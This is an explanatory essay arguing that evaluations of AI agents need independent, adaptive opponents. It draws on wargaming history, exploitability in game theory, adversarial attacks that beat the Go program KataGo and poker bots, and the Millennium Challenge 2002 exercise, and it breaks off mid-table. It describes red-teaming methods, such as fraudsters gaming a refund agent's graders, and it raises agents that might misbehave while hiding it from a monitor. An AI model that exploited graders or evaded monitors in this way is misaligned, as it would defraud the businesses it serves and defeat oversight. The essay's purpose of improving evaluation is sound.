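# Independent opponents in the evaluation of AI agents: what wargaming teaches

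## Wargames, agent evaluations and the case for an opponent

A wargame is a simulated conflict in which people make decisions for opposing sides and then have to continue from the results. Armed forces have used wargames for two centuries to train officers and find weak points in plans before an enemy does. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and acting on an environment. For example, an agent might read a customer's complaint, look up the order and refund the money. Before developers release an agent, they usually run evaluations, in which they give it a task and score what it does.

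Wargames and agent evaluations both put a decision-maker into an artificial situation to learn about a real one. The main difference is that a wargame usually includes people trying to make the player fail, and an agent evaluation usually does not. Wargamers have long argued about how much these opponents add, how organisers come to restrict them, and who should decide whether they have won. Those arguments are relevant to AI agents to the extent that released agents also meet people who want them to fail.

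### The parts of a wargame

Modern wargaming began in Prussia in the 1820s. George Leopold von Reisswitz and his son, a junior officer, developed a map game called Kriegsspiel (German for "wargame"). In 1824, a demonstration persuaded General von Müffling, the chief of the Prussian General Staff, to recommend it to the whole army. Two teams wrote orders on paper and gave them to an umpire, who moved blocks across a map, rolled dice for casualties and showed only the troops that both sides could see. Other armies took up the idea in earnest after Prussia defeated France in the war of 1870. Much of this design survives, including the secrecy of each side's plans and the use of a third party to rule on what happened.

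A modern game has more roles, though in a small one the same person may fill several. The players are the people whose decisions drive events. Blue is the side whose plan, forces or system the organisers want to test, and Red plays the opponent. The scenario gives both sides a starting position and a background story. A control cell (many wargamers say "white cell") runs the game and may intervene in it. The adjudicator, or umpire, decides what each move achieves, using a rulebook, professional judgement or both. In the after-action review, which may come at the end or every day, the participants discuss what happened and why. Most of these roles appear in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017), which treats adversarial play as perhaps the key characteristic of wargaming. It quotes William McCarty Little, a US naval officer who in 1912 attributed the power of wargames to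 "a live, vigorous enemy in the next room".

Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar, who run wargames at the US Naval War College, describe a typical game in *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames* (2025). The players and an opposing team each choose a course of action and write orders. Adjudicators, often experts in the subject, then debate the outcome using the best data available, their own judgement and sometimes dice. The players have to respond to whatever the adjudicators decide, which is one of the things that separates a wargame from a discussion. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* lists such consequences among the essentials of any wargame, along with decisions by players and friction that makes those decisions hard.

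The term "red team" is used inconsistently. In its plainest sense, it means the group that plays Red, the enemy side in a wargame. The UK Ministry of Defence calls those players the red cell and reserves "red team" for a group that challenges an organisation's plans and assumptions. American usage is broader. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2025) traces the "red-teaming" of AI systems back through cybersecurity to American wargames in which blue teams faced red ones. In AI the meaning is looser still, and often covers any attempt to make a model produce output that its developers do not want.

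People also confuse wargames with live exercises and computer simulations. According to *Additional Actions Could Enhance DOD's Wargaming Efforts* (2023), a US Government Accountability Office review for Congress, an exercise moves actual forces and equipment, while a wargame does not. A simulation is a model that runs forward in time, and analysts use it mostly to get numbers. A wargame can include a simulation, for instance to calculate how many missiles get through, but NATO Allied Command Transformation does not count an event as a wargame if software makes all the decisions.

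For an agent that handles refunds, the exercise would be a trial in the real shop, with staff posing as customers. The simulation would be a statistical model of claims and payouts. The wargame would be a copy of the shop in which a person or another AI tries to cheat the agent. Even this might not count as a wargame under NATO's strict test, because the decision-maker being evaluated is software. The label matters little, since any lessons that carry over from wargaming do so because agent evaluations involve the same roles.

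### The parts of an agent evaluation

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, includes a worked example in which a frustrated customer wants a refund. The agent has tools to check the customer's identity, fetch the refund policy, issue a refund and send a confirmation. The environment is what those tools act on, here the shop's tickets and payment records. A task is a single test with defined inputs and criteria for success. Each attempt at a task is a trial, and the transcript is the complete record of a trial, including every use of a tool. A second AI often plays the customer in evaluations of this kind.

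Graders, which may be test programs, people or other AIs, then score the trial. Anthropic's refund task combines several graders. One program checks the records to confirm that the ticket is resolved and the refund processed. Another checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, kept the refund to 100 or less and sent the confirmation. The task also has a limit of ten turns. A language model with a written rubric judges whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and relied on the policy it had fetched. Since an agent may pass a task once and fail it the next time, developers run many trials, and how they combine the results matters. An agent that succeeds three times in four has a 42 per cent chance (0.75³) of passing three trials in a row.

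*Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) has already matched wargaming practices to the weaknesses of AI evaluations, mainly from the adjudicator's perspective. Compared role by role, wargames and AI evaluations match fairly well, except in the last row of the table.

| In a wargame | In the refund evaluation | Where the likeness gives out |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | The agent | Wargamers want to know why Blue chose a move; evaluators mostly count results |
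| Scenario | The task, the shop's records, the refund policy | In a wargame two sides or more change the situation as they compete |
| Control cell | The developers and the software that runs the trials | Controllers can step in during play; the software usually runs unattended |
| Adjudicator | The grader | An umpire rules on each move as it comes; a grader usually rules once, at the end |
| After-action review | A reading of the transcripts | Evaluators can skip it and still report a score |
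| Red | Nobody | The simulated customer wants only what the policy allows |

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, increasingly analyses agents' transcripts alongside their pass rates, because a bug in the test can stop an agent from finishing a task it could otherwise do. In one early analysis, its researchers reviewed the activity of agents built on nine models across 71 hacking challenges.

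Agent evaluations are easier to repeat than wargames. The UK Ministry of Defence lists among the limits of wargames that they cannot be reproduced, because players choose differently the second time and remember the first. A developer can restore the shop's records, restart the agent and run the same trial a thousand times. The evaluation can therefore measure how often an outcome occurs, rather than only describe how it came about once. This advantage shrinks when a human opponent takes part, because that person will remember earlier trials even if the agent does not.

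### What counts as an opponent

An evaluation is unopposed if no other actor tries to defeat, deceive or exploit the agent. It is opposed if at least one other actor has aims that conflict with the agent's and chooses its own moves. Several familiar features of agent evaluations look like opposition but lack conflicting aims, independent choice of moves, or both.

A test of a refund agent might consist of a file of five hundred hostile messages, each an attempt to talk the agent into paying out. The file records moves that an opponent made or might have made, but no opponent is there to respond to the agent. Message 212 is the same whatever the agent replied to message 211, and a developer who has the file can adjust the agent until it passes.

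The AI playing the simulated customer, by contrast, chooses its own words and reacts to the agent's replies, but it is not an opponent. In Anthropic's task the customer is cross, but it wants a refund and the agent's job is to provide one, so their aims do not conflict. If a developer tells the same AI to obtain a refund that the policy forbids, it becomes an opponent. Anthropic does something similar in some of its own tests, where simulated users put models under pressure through long adversarial conversations.

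A hard environment is also different from an opponent. The payment system may time out, the order number may be missing and the policy may contradict itself. Wargamers call such problems friction, and a good test should probably include plenty of it. But a payment system does not fail more often because the agent handles failures badly, whereas someone after the shop's money would look for that weakness.

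A monitor is a second system that watches the agent, for example by reading each refund it proposes and holding back the suspicious ones. The monitor can block the agent's actions, but it isn't usually an opponent, because both ordinarily serve the same shop. Their aims do conflict when evaluators want to know whether an agent would misbehave if it could hide it. In that case, a monitor that can choose and change its methods is a full opponent.

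Real opponents vary in how much freedom they have. The organisers set a scripted opponent's moves, or its defeat, in advance. A Red team that may do as it likes until the last afternoon is still scripted if the timetable has Blue winning then. In free play, each side chooses its own moves within stated limits, and nobody has fixed the outcome in advance. An adaptive opponent changes its moves in response to what it learns about the side it faces. Free play permits adaptation but does not guarantee it. For example, a fraudster who tries one story on the refund agent, fails and goes away has played freely without adapting. The fraudster would be adapting if they instead asked which evidence the shop accepts, produced it, and returned the next day with a second account.

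NATO Allied Command Transformation accepts scripted events as a way to put players under pressure, because they give the organisers more control than an active enemy does. Scripted tests can also be repeated, which a developer needs in order to tell whether this week's version of an agent is worse than last week's. But players can learn the script. Compton and colleagues warn that players who face an algorithm instead of a live adversary focus on beating the machine, and may come away with a false idea of how a real enemy would fight.

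### The argument in five premises

The case for putting independent opponents into agent evaluations rests on five claims:

1. Deployed agents meet actors who have opposing aims and who adapt.
2. A result against fixed conditions does not bound the result against such actors.
3. Evaluators cannot list those actors' moves in advance.
4. When opponents answer to the tested side, somebody holds them back or overrules them.
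5. A biased adjudicator can undo all the rest.

If all five hold, evaluators who want to know how an agent will fare among hostile actors need an opponent who adapts, has free play and is independent of the tested side. They also need an adjudicator whose rulings others can check.

A reader may accept part of this argument and reject the rest. If hostile actors are common and fixed tests are a poor guide to what they will do, that is a reason to include an opponent, though a company's own staff could play that role. Free play is justified only if nobody can write the moves down beforehand. The case for independence depends entirely on what happens to red teams that lack it.

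CSET points out that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but not that there are none. The UK Ministry of Defence similarly says that wargames can show that an outcome is plausible but not that it is probable. If a fraudster fails to empty the till, for example, the shop has learned only that this fraudster did not manage it with the time and skill they had.

How often agents meet hostile actors must vary a good deal. An agent that sorts a firm's own archive may never meet one, whereas an agent that gives refunds to strangers is a likelier target. Logs from deployed agents would count against the premise if they showed that attempts at fraud were rare and caused small losses, or that people whose first attempt failed did not try another approach. Losses would be a better measure than the number of conversations, since a few persistent people could do most of the damage.

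The claim about fixed conditions is partly a matter of logic. Suppose the refund agent passes 98 of 100 test tasks, and both failures involve a customer who says the parcel arrived empty. Honest customers will run into this weakness about as often as parcels arrive empty, but a fraudster who discovers it will report an empty parcel every time. The 98 per cent pass rate therefore does not guarantee any level of performance against the fraudster. It could still be a decent guide in practice if most agents had few such weaknesses or if opponents seldom found them. To settle that, evaluators would have to test many agents both with and without an opponent. Most of the case for opposed evaluation would be gone if scores without an opponent predicted scores with one to within a margin known beforehand.

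A sufficiently good list of moves would also make a live opponent unnecessary, but such a list is hard to produce. CSET observe that when companies organise red-teaming, they predict what their models will do, and these predictions shape who joins the team and which scenarios it tries. Anyone who writes a list of attacks in advance relies on similar predictions and has the same blind spots. The case for a live opponent would be much weaker if lists written before release turned out to contain nearly all the attacks that later succeeded, or if skilled opponents with free play kept finding attacks already listed. A fair comparison would count kinds of attack, because no list could include every wording of a false claim, though there may not be many ways to defraud a shop.

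A red team is independent to the extent that the tested side does not control its appointment, pay, information, choice of moves or reporting. Military wargames often limit this independence by design. According to NATO Allied Command Transformation, many wargames place the opposing force partly or wholly under the direction of the person who runs the game. GAO found that the organisation that requests a wargame generally pays for it, receives the report and uses the results at its discretion. These arrangements don't prove abuse, since a director may restrain Red so that the game reaches the question it was designed to answer. An inside team may also have an advantage, as a red team inside the shop would know the refund system better than any outsider. To test whether independence matters, evaluators could give an inside team and an outside team the same agent, access and time, then compare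 what they find and how much of it reaches the final report. If there were no difference, independence would add expense without improving the evaluation.

The premise about adjudicators comes from the wargaming scholar Stephen Downes-Martin, who argued that whoever decides how moves turn out controls the reality that everyone else sees, and is therefore the dominant player. Epstein applies this argument to AI. The refund task shows how this could happen without any ill will. Anthropic's graders are suited to a customer who deserves the money. But the customer could instead be a fraudster with a genuine account, who reports that a kettle worth 60 arrived broken, in a shop whose policy is to believe customers when the sum is small. The agent verifies the account, reads the policy, refunds the 60, sends the confirmation and is kind throughout. Every check passes, so the graders record a success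 for the agent even though the opponent has won.

To test this premise, evaluators could give the same transcripts to different graders, some human and some automated. If the ranking of the agents and the main findings stayed the same, the adjudicator would have less power than Downes-Martin supposed. Agreement alone would not be enough, because graders who all looked for a resolved ticket and a polite tone would agree about the kettle too. The evaluators would also have to compare the graders' verdicts with what the shop lost.

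## Why a score on a fixed test does not carry over to an opponent who adapts

A building has two doors, and its guard can watch only one at a time. Each night the guard picks a door at random, choosing door A 80 per cent of the time and door B 20 per cent. To test the guard, the owner hires an intruder to follow a script, trying door A on 90 per cent of nights and door B on the rest. The guard catches this intruder on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74 per cent of nights.

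An intruder who has learned the guard's pattern will do better than the script by always taking door B, where the guard will catch them 20 per cent of the time. A guard who split the nights evenly between the doors would catch 50 per cent of intruders, whatever they did. But the even guard would also score only 50 per cent against the script, so an owner who relies on the scripted test will keep the 80/20 guard, who is easier to beat for a thief who knows the pattern.

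### Best response and exploitability

Write v(G, I) for the chance that the guard catches the intruder when the guard follows strategy G and the intruder follows strategy I. A fixed test measures this value for a single I that the tester chose. The best response to G, written b(G), is the intruder's strategy that makes the value as low as possible:

v(G, b(G)) = min over I of v(G, I)

The value of the game, v*, is the most that a guard can secure against an intruder who best-responds:

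v* = max over G of min over I of v(G, I)

A guard who watches door A with probability p catches a best-responding intruder with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. Setting p to 0.5 makes that as large as it can be, so v* is 0.5. Exploitability is the distance by which a strategy falls short of v* when the opponent plays its best response:

e(G) = v* − v(G, b(G))

For the 80/20 guard, the shortfall is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) defines it the same way and, when an agent plays both sides of a game, averages it over the two. The average is zero only at a Nash equilibrium, where neither side could gain by changing only its own strategy.

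| Guard | Catches the scripted intruder | Catches a best-responding intruder | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always at door A | 90% | 0% | 0.5 |
| 80/20 | 74% | 20% | 0.3 |
| Even | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Testing against the script ranks the three guards in exactly the wrong order, and they would get worse if the owner trained them on it. Once a guard spends more than half the nights at door A, each additional tenth raises the score against the script by 8 points and lowers the result against a best response by 10. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same warning about games with hidden information, where an agent can do well against fixed opponents by exploiting their quirks and still be exploitable itself.

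Repeating the test does not help either. Ten thousand nights with the scripted intruder would let the owner estimate the 74 per cent score to within about a point, but would not reveal the 20 per cent score against an intruder who adapts.

### Which way the error runs

A best response is the opponent strategy that does the most damage to the tested side, so the tested side does at least as well against any fixed opponent as it would against a best response. This is true even of an opponent who does nothing, provided that a real opponent could also choose to do nothing. A fixed test can therefore only overstate how well the tested side would do against a best response, though by an unknown amount. What this error means for the evaluator depends on the agent's purpose.

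A test without attackers overstates the safety of agents that have to resist attack, such as the guard and the refund agent. A good result on such a test doesn't show whether the agent can resist attack, but a bad result is still informative, because an agent that pays out wrongly to honest customers is unlikely to do better with dishonest ones.

Sometimes the agent being tested is the attacker. Suppose evaluators want to know whether an agent could break into a company's network, and they give it a practice network that nobody defends. This test usually overstates the agent's success, since a real company might notice the intrusion and cut it off. An agent that can't get into the undefended network probably couldn't get into a defended one, assuming the evaluators gave it a fair chance and the test had no bugs. If it does get in, they still don't know how it would fare against a defender.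 Failure without a defender is therefore some reassurance about an agent's dangerous abilities, but passing a test with no attacker gives very little reassurance about its vulnerability.

The reasoning above assumed an opponent who has the option of doing nothing, and takes it whenever any other action would help the attacker. Ordinary staff do not behave like that, and they can create openings that an empty environment lacks. This exception matters most for the attacking agent. A hurried administrator might reset a password over the phone, and an agent that makes its money by sending false invoices will fail completely on a network with no clerk to pay them.

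In poker, how much a player can win depends on the opponent's mistakes. Two perfect players who take turns in each seat will break even in the long run, so a player can only expect to win against someone who plays imperfectly. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) measures this with a "best-response ceiling", the most that any player with full knowledge of a particular opponent could win from them per hand, which is higher for worse opponents. The best move can also depend on the opponent. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) describes a gamble taken by a superhuman program for a chess variant in which players cannot see the whole board. The gamble wins at least half the time against any opponent, but against a weak one the program would probably have done better to decline it and play out the ending.

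If an agent fails in an environment with no users or defenders, that therefore rules out only attacks that work without anyone else's help. To test for other attacks, evaluators would have to add ordinary users who make mistakes, as well as defenders.

### Superhuman Go programs and the attackers that beat them

The guard is a toy with an obvious flaw, but Go can be used to check whether a very strong player also has weaknesses to exploit. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, capture groups of stones by surrounding them, and compete for territory. In 2022 KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program, and it played far better than any human. It had trained by playing against itself, so its opponent had always shared its habits.

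Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, froze a copy of KataGo and trained a second program purely to beat it. Because the frozen copy did not change, it was part of the environment, and finding a best response to it became an ordinary learning problem. The attacker could run KataGo's neural network on any position but had no access to its weights, and during games it could only place stones or pass. It started from random play against an early version of KataGo and moved on to stronger versions as it began to win.

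The first attacker won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo's latest network playing without any look-ahead, after training with 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules that computers use. This is partly a technicality. Timbers and colleagues, who had found a similar exploit against their own copy of AlphaZero, another self-taught program, pointed out that human players would have removed the dead stones and given AlphaZero the win.

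Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. So they trained a new attacker against the patched program, and its wins could not be attributed to the scoring. The new attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning was typically above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often changed only one move before the capture.

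The new attacker won 95.7 per cent of 1,052 games against a patched KataGo that searched 4,096 positions before each move, enough search to make it much stronger than the best humans. More search helped, but an unpatched KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games when it searched ten million positions a move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware.

This attacker is bad at Go. Amateurs beat it, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals, so you cannot predict who will win from a single rating for each player. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then used the same strategy himself, winning more than 90 per cent of the time against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

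KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded by starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions with such rings. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. In one, the attacker and defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers built a Go program on a different kind of neural network, in case the weakness came from the original kind. The table combines their results with those of Wang and colleagues. The figures in brackets are the number of positions searched per move.

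| Defence | Losses to earlier attackers | Losses to an attacker trained on the defended program |
|---|---|---|
| Rule against early passing | None in 1,000 games | 95.7% (4,096) |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2023 | None in 50 games (32) | 47% (4,096) |
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 | None to the original ring attacker | 65% (4,096) |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent | 42% (65,536) |
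| Different kind of network | 2.5% (512) | 78% (65,536) |

Every defended program did well against existing attacks but lost many games to an attacker that had trained on it. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took few resources relative to the attack itself. A developer who repairs an agent and then reruns the attack that prompted the repair will therefore nearly always get a good result, even though the agent might still lose many games to an attacker that adapts. Another attacker exploited a different kind of weakness in KataGo's December 2023 network. It won 91 per cent of games (at 512 positions a move) by getting KataGo to give away two stones for nothing, and no collection of ring positions would have revealed that weakness.

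The defences did help. *Beyond the Board*, an account of the same experiments for general readers, reports that the 65 per cent win rate against the December 2023 network fell to 27 per cent when KataGo searched 65,536 positions. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more such training would eventually make KataGo impractical to exploit. In May 2024, however, Tseng and colleagues still beat an even newer network in 56 per cent of games with the same amount of search.

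In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, lost the first game of a match against KataGo badly and then won the next two, as 강 reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026). A Chinese newspaper report, 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), describes how Shin switched after the defeat to an opening that filled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. He had a lead to protect because the match rules gave him a two-stone start, worth about 17 points. KataGo also had only 20 seconds a move. Three games on those terms are weak evidence about KataGo, but they illustrate fairly well what an adaptive opponent does after losing.

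Similar results have come from other games. *VGC-Bench* (2025) took its highest-rated agent for competitive Pokémon at each of four team-pool sizes and trained an exploiter against each one. All four exploiters ended up winning about 100 per cent of the time. The best of the agents had won matches against a player who had qualified for the world championships, but strong players worked out how it played after enough games in a row. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents trained against a population of opponents were mostly harder to exploit than an agent without that training, but a trained exploiter still beat every one of them more than half the time.

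### Poker programs and the local best response

Poker allows a more exact comparison between the two kinds of test because it has a natural unit of loss. Players of two-handed no-limit Texas hold'em measure results in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand) per hand, or mBB. A program that always folded at its first action would lose 750 mBB.

Every match among the top three programs in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition had a winning margin of less than 24 mBB. These results suggested that all three were very good and about equally strong. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) tested two of them, Slumbot and Act1, along with two older programs from the University of Alberta.

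The game is too large to compute a full best response, so Lisý and Bowling devised an approximation called local best response. It is given the program's strategy, meaning the probability of each action with each possible hand. Whenever the program acts, local best response uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of the hands the program might hold. It then makes the bet with the highest expected return, assuming that both players will only check or call afterward. Local best response plays legal poker, so its winnings are a lower bound on the most an opponent could win.

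Local best response won more than 3,180 mBB a hand from every program (with 97.5 per cent confidence), over four times what the programs would have lost by always folding. Even when Lisý and Bowling allowed it only to call or fold, it won between 407 and 1,048 mBB a hand, many times more than the competition's best programs won from one another. The ranking also changed. Slumbot had beaten Act1 in the competition but lost more to local best response, up to 4,020 mBB a hand compared with 3,302 for Act1.

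A tester who restricts the opponent's actions can also wrongly conclude that a program is sound. Lisý and Bowling tested a program that took full account of the cards but had planned for only four actions: fold, call, bet the size of the pot or bet everything. Local best response lost 536 mBB a hand to it when limited to those four actions, but won 2,403 mBB a hand against the same program when allowed to choose from 56 bet sizes.

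Later poker programs did better against opponents built to exploit them. *DeepStack* (2017) reports that local best response failed to exploit the program of that name under a variety of settings, and lost to it by more than 350 mBB. Either DeepStack was much less exploitable than its predecessors or finding its weaknesses required an attacker that looked further ahead. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained best-response opponents against successive versions of an agent for Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. These opponents won about 1.0 units a round from an early version and about 0.25 from later ones. The poker results are more encouraging than the Go results and suggest that developers can reduce exploitability.

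An agent can also lose much of this protection if it is set up to behave the same way every time, which testers have good reason to want. The Pokémon agent in *PokaiTrainer* (2026) calculates a mixture of moves, as the even guard does. An opponent who knows the mixture gains 0.0004 per decision on average, on a scale where a win is 1 and a loss is −1. If the agent instead always plays the most likely move in the mixture, as it did in some of its evaluations, the opponent gains 0.117.

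Even a very strong opponent can miss much of an agent's weakness if it does not adapt. In a small poker game, Timbers and colleagues set a deliberately ordinary agent against a program that played almost exactly at equilibrium. The program won, but it collected only 30 per cent of what a best response could have taken. Equilibrium play protects the player who uses it but is not tailored to the other side's mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the equilibrium is to choose at random, and a random player only breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock.

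Some tests of language models now use opponents that adapt. *Game Arena* (2026), which sets language models against each other at two-player poker, shows both players' cards after every hand so that each model can learn its opponent's habits. It instructs the models to play at equilibrium by default and to depart from it only to exploit the opponent. But the models adapt only to one another, so a model could rank first despite a weakness that no opponent found.

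### Whether a best response is too strong an opponent

Real thieves do not know the guard's exact probabilities, and few attackers can spend months training a program against one target. One could fairly object that a test against a best response measures a danger nobody faces, and that an owner who plans for it will give up performance for a guarantee they do not need.

The guard example shows when this is right. Suppose a share q of intruders learn the pattern and the rest behave like the script. The 80/20 guard catches 0.74 − 0.54q of them and the even guard catches half, so the 80/20 guard is better as long as q is below about 44 per cent. In a quiet district where nobody studies the building, the scripted test picks the right guard. But q may not stay low, because thieves who find that door B works will come back and tell others.

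An intruder may also need only a few nights to learn the pattern. One who watches the building for five nights and then picks the door where the guard appeared less often will pick door B 94 per cent of the time, and the guard will catch them on about 23 per cent of attempts. Always picking door B, the best response, would only lower that to 20 per cent.

Access makes a larger difference in Go. Wang and colleagues' ring attacker won only 6.1 and 3.5 per cent of its games against two other superhuman programs that it had never trained against. But human players who understood its strategy could adapt it, and they have since used it to beat several other programs. Attackers can also run their own copy of any openly published program, such as KataGo.

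It is sensible to measure how much work an opponent must do to learn to beat a program. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one losing line and a program that always resigns are equally exploitable, since a perfect opponent beats both every time. The strong program is harder to learn to beat. Tseng and colleagues accordingly judge a Go program partly by the computing power needed to train an attacker that beats it. After the nine rounds of attack and defence, a new attacker trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing power won 81 per cent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions a move, but only 4 per cent when it searched 4,096. An owner can act on that result, for example by paying for more search.

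The objection is strongest where the two sides share some interests. In a cooperative game, the most damaging partner is one who refuses to play, and a score of zero with that partner tells us nothing about the agent. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) deals with this by limiting the adversary to rational play, which rules out sabotage for its own sake. The adversary still found a serious weakness. An agent that scored 240 with a copy of itself scored 4.6 with a partner who behaved sensibly but did not share the agent's habit of passing others clockwise. A tester could similarly restrict a refund agent's opponent to people who want the shop's money but also want to avoid prison.

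*StratFormer* (2026) notes that a best response can become highly exploitable if it assumes the wrong things about the opponent. An intruder who always takes door B will meet the guard every night once the guard moves there. Similarly, an attacker trained against last month's agent is a scripted opponent for this month's. When exploitability cannot be computed exactly, *NashPG* (2025) trains a new exploiter from scratch against each saved version of the agent.

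Even a new exploiter can fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's strength. Timbers and colleagues' exploiter learned to beat an early version of their chess program but not the later versions, which were still weak by the standards of chess programs. They suspected that it had won too rarely against the later versions to learn anything.

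## Millennium Challenge 2002 and the line between constraint and scripting

An opponent can also fail because the organisers prevent it from winning. In the summer of 2002 the US military ran Millennium Challenge 2002, a simulated war against a fictional country on the Persian Gulf. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the opposing side, Red, and knocked out much of the American fleet in his opening attack. The organisers restored the ships, restricted what Red could do and eventually gave orders directly to Red's forces, and the American side, Blue, won.

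People have argued ever since about whether the organisers rigged the exercise or ran it in the only way they could. They had to rely mostly on interviews until 2024, when the Pentagon declassified part of a report that Van Riper had written on 12 August 2002, three days before the exercise ended. The release followed an eleven-year review by five agencies (National Security Archive, 2024). The report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (Van Riper, 2002), goes through the limits on Red one by one, usually with the organisers' reason and his estimate of how much each limit weakened the test. He calls the estimates subjective, and he had given up his command because of some of the limits he describes.

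### A concept to be tested against a determined enemy

US Joint Forces Command, which developed ways for the army, navy, air force and marines to fight together, organised the exercise. Congress had told the command to combine live troops with simulation. Myers (2002), in *Millennium Challenge 2002*, puts the cost at $250 million. About 13,500 people took part.

The command wanted to assess a concept called rapid decisive operations. Blue would win quickly by attacking whatever held the enemy together, including its money, communications and political support, rather than by wearing down its forces. The command called this approach "effects-based operations". Blue would choose targets using an "operational net assessment", a large body of analysis about how the enemy worked and how it would react. A small permanent headquarters would let the operation start without the usual delay.

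According to Myers, an analyst at the command, the hypothesis was that an American force of 2007 with these three things could carry out rapid decisive operations "against a determined 2007 enemy". The hypothesis includes a determined enemy, so an exercise in which Red could not fight back properly would not test it.

The command had tried out the same ideas in May 2001 in a smaller experiment, Unified Vision 2001. In its scenario, described in *Pre-9-11 Exercise Forecasted First War of 21st Century* (Garamone, 2002), a terrorist network with global connections operated from an unstable, landlocked country. The participants concluded that military force alone could not defeat such an enemy. After the attacks of 11 September and the war in Afghanistan, an official at the command said that they had "nailed it pretty darned close". The enemy was realistic, but that does not show that the plan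 for defeating it would have worked.

Van Riper thought that Unified Vision had not shown this either. Micah Zenko, author of a book on red teams, describes the dispute in War on the Rocks. The organisers had assumed that future American sensors would be good enough to eliminate some of Red's assets. The command then told Congress that the experiment had corroborated effects-based operations. When Van Riper objected, he was promised that the following year's event would be "a free play and honest exercise".

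Just before Millennium Challenge began, General William Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, repeated the promise in public, calling the exercise free play and saying that Red could win. He also expected most of what was being tested to work, as DVIDS's *Largest Military Experiment to Test Transformation Theories* records. The command's analysis plan, which Van Riper quotes, defined success as "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the concept and did not include rejecting it. But Major General Dean Cash, who directed the experimental work, said at a press briefing that September that he worked hard to make concepts fail and dropped those whose failures he could not fix (*Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, 2002).

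### The first strike and the two counts of ships

Van Riper played a rogue general who controlled the south of his country. On 25 July, Blue and its regional partners sent him eight demands with a deadline of 10 a.m. on 27 July. He had tried twice to open talks, and he knew that the United States had announced a policy of pre-emption. After watching a second group of amphibious ships enter the Gulf early on 27 July, he concluded that he had to strike first.

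Red's communications were hard to intercept because couriers carried the most sensitive messages and control towers signalled to aircraft with lights instead of radio. On 26 July Red rehearsed the attack over land with about two-thirds of the aircraft it meant to use, and saw no reaction from Blue. The real attack combined missiles from commercial ships with aircraft flying in radio silence. Jones reports in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes* that the attack destroyed 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, within ten minutes. The figure in older accounts is 16.

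Van Riper compares the control cell's ruling on the damage with the assessment of a retired naval officer who had spent 30 years in surface warfare and commanded a unit that teaches sailors damage control. The officer assessed what the missile hits would have done to each ship and distinguished ships that were destroyed from ships that were only out of action, so "sunk" is probably too strong a word for some of them. The control cell ruled that Blue had lost four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship, and it treated several vessels that the officer had judged out of action as fully operational. Van Riper calls the official number "re-engineered" because the control cell based it on the minimum number of ships Blue needed to continue. He adds that similar gaps between the models' results and the official rulings continued throughout the exercise, including on land and in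 the air.

The models also had faults, some of which hurt Blue. One fault prevented Blue's missiles from shooting down enemy missiles launched from aircraft. When the naval officer removed every hit by an air-launched missile and counted again, only one more ship survived, the cruiser *Antietam*.

Kernan described two more faults. Live amphibious ships were taking part off the American coast, where commercial shipping confined them to certain lanes. The simulation copied their positions, so the simulated fleet suddenly appeared within sight of the enemy's shore, although the Navy would normally have stayed over the horizon. The organisers had also switched off the simulated ships' self-defence systems because they kept firing at civilian ships and aircraft. The naval officer's recount did not correct for any missiles launched from ships and land that those systems would have stopped.

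The losses are therefore weak evidence about how a real fleet would have fared, but much better evidence about the operational net assessment, which was supposed to warn Blue of what the enemy would do. Cash, who could see both sides' plans, said that the staff had "absolutely no idea" that Red was about to strike, though Blue's commander had a feeling that something was coming. The misplaced ships do not explain that failure. Van Riper quotes an assessment from 15 July in which Blue noted that Red's flying was consistent with training for simultaneous missile attacks on an important American ship, but Blue did not act on it.

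### How Red lost its freedom to choose

The organisers limited Red before play began and added more limits after it started. Van Riper lists many, and the table gives the main ones in roughly the order they took effect.

| Limit on Red | Organisers' reason | Van Riper's estimate of the effect on the test |
|---|---|---|
| No attacks on Blue's forces as they moved into the Gulf before the start | Blue could not revise its orders in that period | Moderate |
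| No major attacks between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m., except in response to Blue | Too few Blue staff and simulator operators for the night | Significant |
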